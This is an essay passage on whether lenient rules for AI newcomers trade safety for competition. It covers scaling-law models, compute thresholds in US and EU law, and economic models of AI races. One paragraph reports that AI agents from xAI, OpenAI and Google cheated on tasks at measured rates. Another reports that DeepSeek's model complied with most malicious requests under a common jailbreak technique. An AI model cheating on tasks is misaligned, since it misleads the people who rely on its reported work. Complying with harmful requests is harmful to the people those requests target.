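An experiment could train language models on increasingly large datasets with a fixed share of safety labels and check whether the exponent drops from about 0.34 to about 0.25. Published estimates for ordinary training already differ by about that much, so the researchers would need to train a second series of models on performance labels alone, with the same text and methods. The usual formula for a language model's loss includes a constant, 1.69 in the original fit, for the loss that no amount of data removes. Any permanent loss from the safety labels would be included in that constant, so the researchers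 would also need the second series to detect it.

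## Do real markets fit the model, and what should regulators conclude?

Even if language models follow the mixed-label scaling laws, a newcomer benefits only if it can release a less safe model than the incumbent's. Jagadeesan and colleagues give two reasons to think it can. Regulation places stricter requirements on companies that train models with a lot of computing power, and the public is more likely to discover a large company's safety failures because more people use its model. They also cite work by Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2023) on how the public scrutiny that comes with joining the S&P 500 index can harm a company's performance.

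### Size thresholds in law

Their two examples of such regulation are President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's bill SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, a few weeks after the preprint appeared, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. One of Newsom's objections was that the bill's size threshold would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

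The rules that replaced them also count the arithmetic operations in a model's training run:

| Rule | Status | Size threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | revoked January 2025 | 10^26 operations |
| California SB 1047 | vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 operations and a training cost of $100 million |
| California SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
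| EU AI Act, tier for models with "systemic risk" | in force since August 2025 | 10^25 operations |

A threshold of this kind applies to newcomers and incumbents alike, so the law treats an entrant more lightly only if its training compute stays below the threshold. xAI was still a newcomer when it released Grok 3, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 operations to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that makes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold.

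The revenue test in SB 53 fits the premise better. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. The heaviest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act, which Jagadeesan and colleagues cite when they extend their argument to social media, depend on users instead of revenue. They begin at 45 million monthly users, which few newcomers reach.

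Most of these duties, however, concern disclosure, whereas the model's safety limit caps how unsafe an AI system may be. A developer can publish a bad test result and still comply with a disclosure rule. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary. If incumbents face a stricter limit, it probably comes more from lawsuits, bad press and their own promises than from statutes.

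That could change in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress in December 2026. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards. Either would create something close to the safety limit in Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt's model, and an entrant with a frontier model would presumably face the same limit as OpenAI. The third bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally set requirements that varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version contains no binding federal safety standards.

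### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Contrary to the theorem, critics of AI regulation often argue that safety rules keep newcomers out. Audits, paperwork and lawyers cost about the same regardless of a company's size. A $2 million bill is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20 percent for one that earns $10 million. The theorem leaves out these costs because it assumes that companies give up only performance for safety.

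Some evidence for this comes from privacy law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites as the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15 percent for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so the vendor market became 17 percent more concentrated.

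The usual reply is that size thresholds exempt small companies. Thresholds work well for a start-up far from the frontier, but less well for a company like xAI in its early years, with a huge training run and little revenue. Still, SB 1047's threshold combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million, and a few million dollars for audits is unlikely to deter a company that can pay for such a training run. Delay might deter it, because if a regulator must approve each release, a three-month wait hurts a company with a single product and no other income more than it hurts Google.

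### DeepSeek, Character.AI and xAI

DeepSeek entered the market about as fast as the theorem would allow. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Within weeks, Italy had blocked its app, and Australia and Taiwan had barred it from government devices. That September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. A less safe model did win users quickly, but it drew scrutiny almost as quickly, though much of that scrutiny concerned privacy and China.

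Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, was far smaller than OpenAI or Google. Families sued it over the deaths of underage users, and in October 2026 it announced bankruptcy. The lawsuits show that a small company cannot count on going unnoticed when its product is linked to deaths, though they may not have caused the bankruptcy.

Comparisons between models give the premise mixed support. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which records how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Grok 4.7, from the newcomer xAI, cheated in 50.9 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8 percent, as one would expect if newcomers could be less careful. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, and Google is the largest and most closely watched of the three companies. Its Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8 percent, so Google's two models differed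 more from each other than xAI's did from OpenAI's.

### Data, users and survival

DeepSeek also had a bigger problem than data. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the obstacle was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, and that money had never been an issue. Most other newcomers would find money an obstacle too. Jagadeesan and colleagues mention computing power when they introduce the barriers to entry, but they do not list omitting it from the model among their preprint's limitations.

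*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds switching costs. An AI agent that has learned a user's habits and preferences is hard to replace, because a new one must learn them again. The paper also cites work on both sides of whether data gives incumbents an advantage. Villalobos and colleagues (2022) suggest that good public training data may run short, which would make an incumbent's user records more valuable. Hagiu and Wright (2025) argue that such records can give little advantage if rivals can get similar data or if learning soon levels off.

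Jagadeesan and colleagues concede that users care about different requests, as a programmer and a novelist would. A newcomer could specialise in one kind of request, which might lower the barriers to entry further for reasons unrelated to safety. They also leave out companies that build services on another developer's model and so need much less data and computing power than that developer did.

The paper also leaves open whether an entrant survives once its success attracts the scrutiny it had escaped. The theorem's formulas give an idea of the damage. In the running example, an entrant with no safety limit needs 5.9 million data points to match an incumbent with unlimited data, and both then have a performance loss of 0.005. If the entrant becomes popular and must meet the incumbent's limit, it has to label a tenth of its data for safety, and its loss rises to about 0.009, nearly twice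 the incumbent's. Its users would leave again unless it had used its time in the lead to collect far more data or had made it hard for them to switch.

### Competition against safety

In their preprint, Jagadeesan and colleagues describe a trade-off for regulators. Stricter scrutiny of dominant companies encourages entry and makes the market more competitive. But the entrants succeed because they can violate safety more without losing their reputation, and the researchers call the result a race to the bottom.

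In the earlier example with an unlimited-data incumbent and L* = 1, a regulator that tightens the incumbent's limit from 0.81 to 0.25 lowers the market-entry threshold from about 760,000 data points to 59. The entrant has no limit, so it labels all its data for performance and has a safety loss of 1. Once it outperforms the incumbent, all users switch to it, and the safety loss they face rises from 0.81 to 1 instead of falling to 0.25 as the regulator intended. Real users would not all move at once. If fewer than three quarters of them switched, the average safety loss would still be lower than before the regulator acted.

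The theorem does not support calling this a "race", because the incumbent's limit is fixed, so the incumbent cannot respond by becoming less safe. There would be a race only if regulators, the public or the incumbent relaxed the standard once a less careful rival appeared, which is quite possible. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

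Equal limits would remove both the problem and the entrant's advantage. By Theorem 5, an entrant with the same limit as an incumbent with unlimited data cannot match the incumbent with any finite dataset. If the incumbent's data is finite, the entrant needs as much. An intermediate limit is not a very good tradeoff either. In the running example, a limit of 0.451 for the entrant closes about half of the safety gap between the two companies but multiplies the data the entrant needs by 15.

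Lenient treatment of newcomers is therefore a poor way for a regulator to get more competitors without losing safety. The regulator could instead set one limit for everyone and reduce the newcomers' other handicaps. In the model, an entrant with the same limit as the incumbent could catch up if it had access to the incumbent's data. In a real market, it would probably need computing power more than data. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and wider access to computing power and data for academic researchers.

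### Other models of competition and safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose model and the specialists who adapt it, with no competition between developers. In the simplest version, revenue depends on how safe the finished product is. Suppose that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, that the developer and one specialist split this equally, and that each spends the square of the number of units it adds. (In the paper they bargain over the shares.) Without regulation each adds 1 unit, for a total of 2. If a regulator requires the finished product to reach 1.8, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to add all 1.8. The developer's profit rises from 3 to 3.6, the specialist's falls from 3 to 0.36, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule. If the regulator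 instead requires 1.1 from the developer and 2.2 from the finished product, safety rises to 2.2 and both companies earn a profit of 3.19. Thresholds based on training compute apply mainly to the developer. In one of the paper's numerical examples, regulating only the developer made all three specialists' products slightly safer, but regulating the specialists as well worked better.

In the model of Choi and colleagues, two companies with equal liability each decide whether to deploy a possibly unsafe technology now or test it first and deploy later. Suppose that the technology is unsafe with probability 0.55, that any flaw affects both companies and that testing always finds it. A company with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe product and loses 1 from an unsafe one. If both wait, each expects to earn 0.225. If only one deploys early and so keeps 90 percent of the later market,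 it expects to earn 0.305 and the other 0.045. Both therefore deploy early, expecting to earn 0.175 each, and expose the public to any flaw that testing would have found. If an early start secured only 60 percent of the later market, both would wait. When tests are less reliable, each company may hold back to learn from the other's mistakes, even though their combined earnings would be higher if they deployed early. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, though "entry" here means early deployment by companies that already have a product. At still higher risk, neither company deploys early. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which low risk sustains a race and high risk rules it out. In the numerical example above, equal rules do not prevent a race, but making it easier for latecomers to win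 customers does, so a policy that helps competition also helps safety.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more pessimistic about competition. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, more goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches the goal. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). More resources per company always speed up the race, but when there are few companies they can also make it safer. Limits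 on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated market. These results don't depend on laxer rules for newcomers, and they count against using lenient rules to attract more newcomers.

Under some conditions, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues favour one kind of newcomer, a public project that puts safety before speed, because its caution would reduce the pressure on private companies to hurry. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, such a project would fail because its stricter safety requirement would keep it from ever matching an incumbent with unlimited data.
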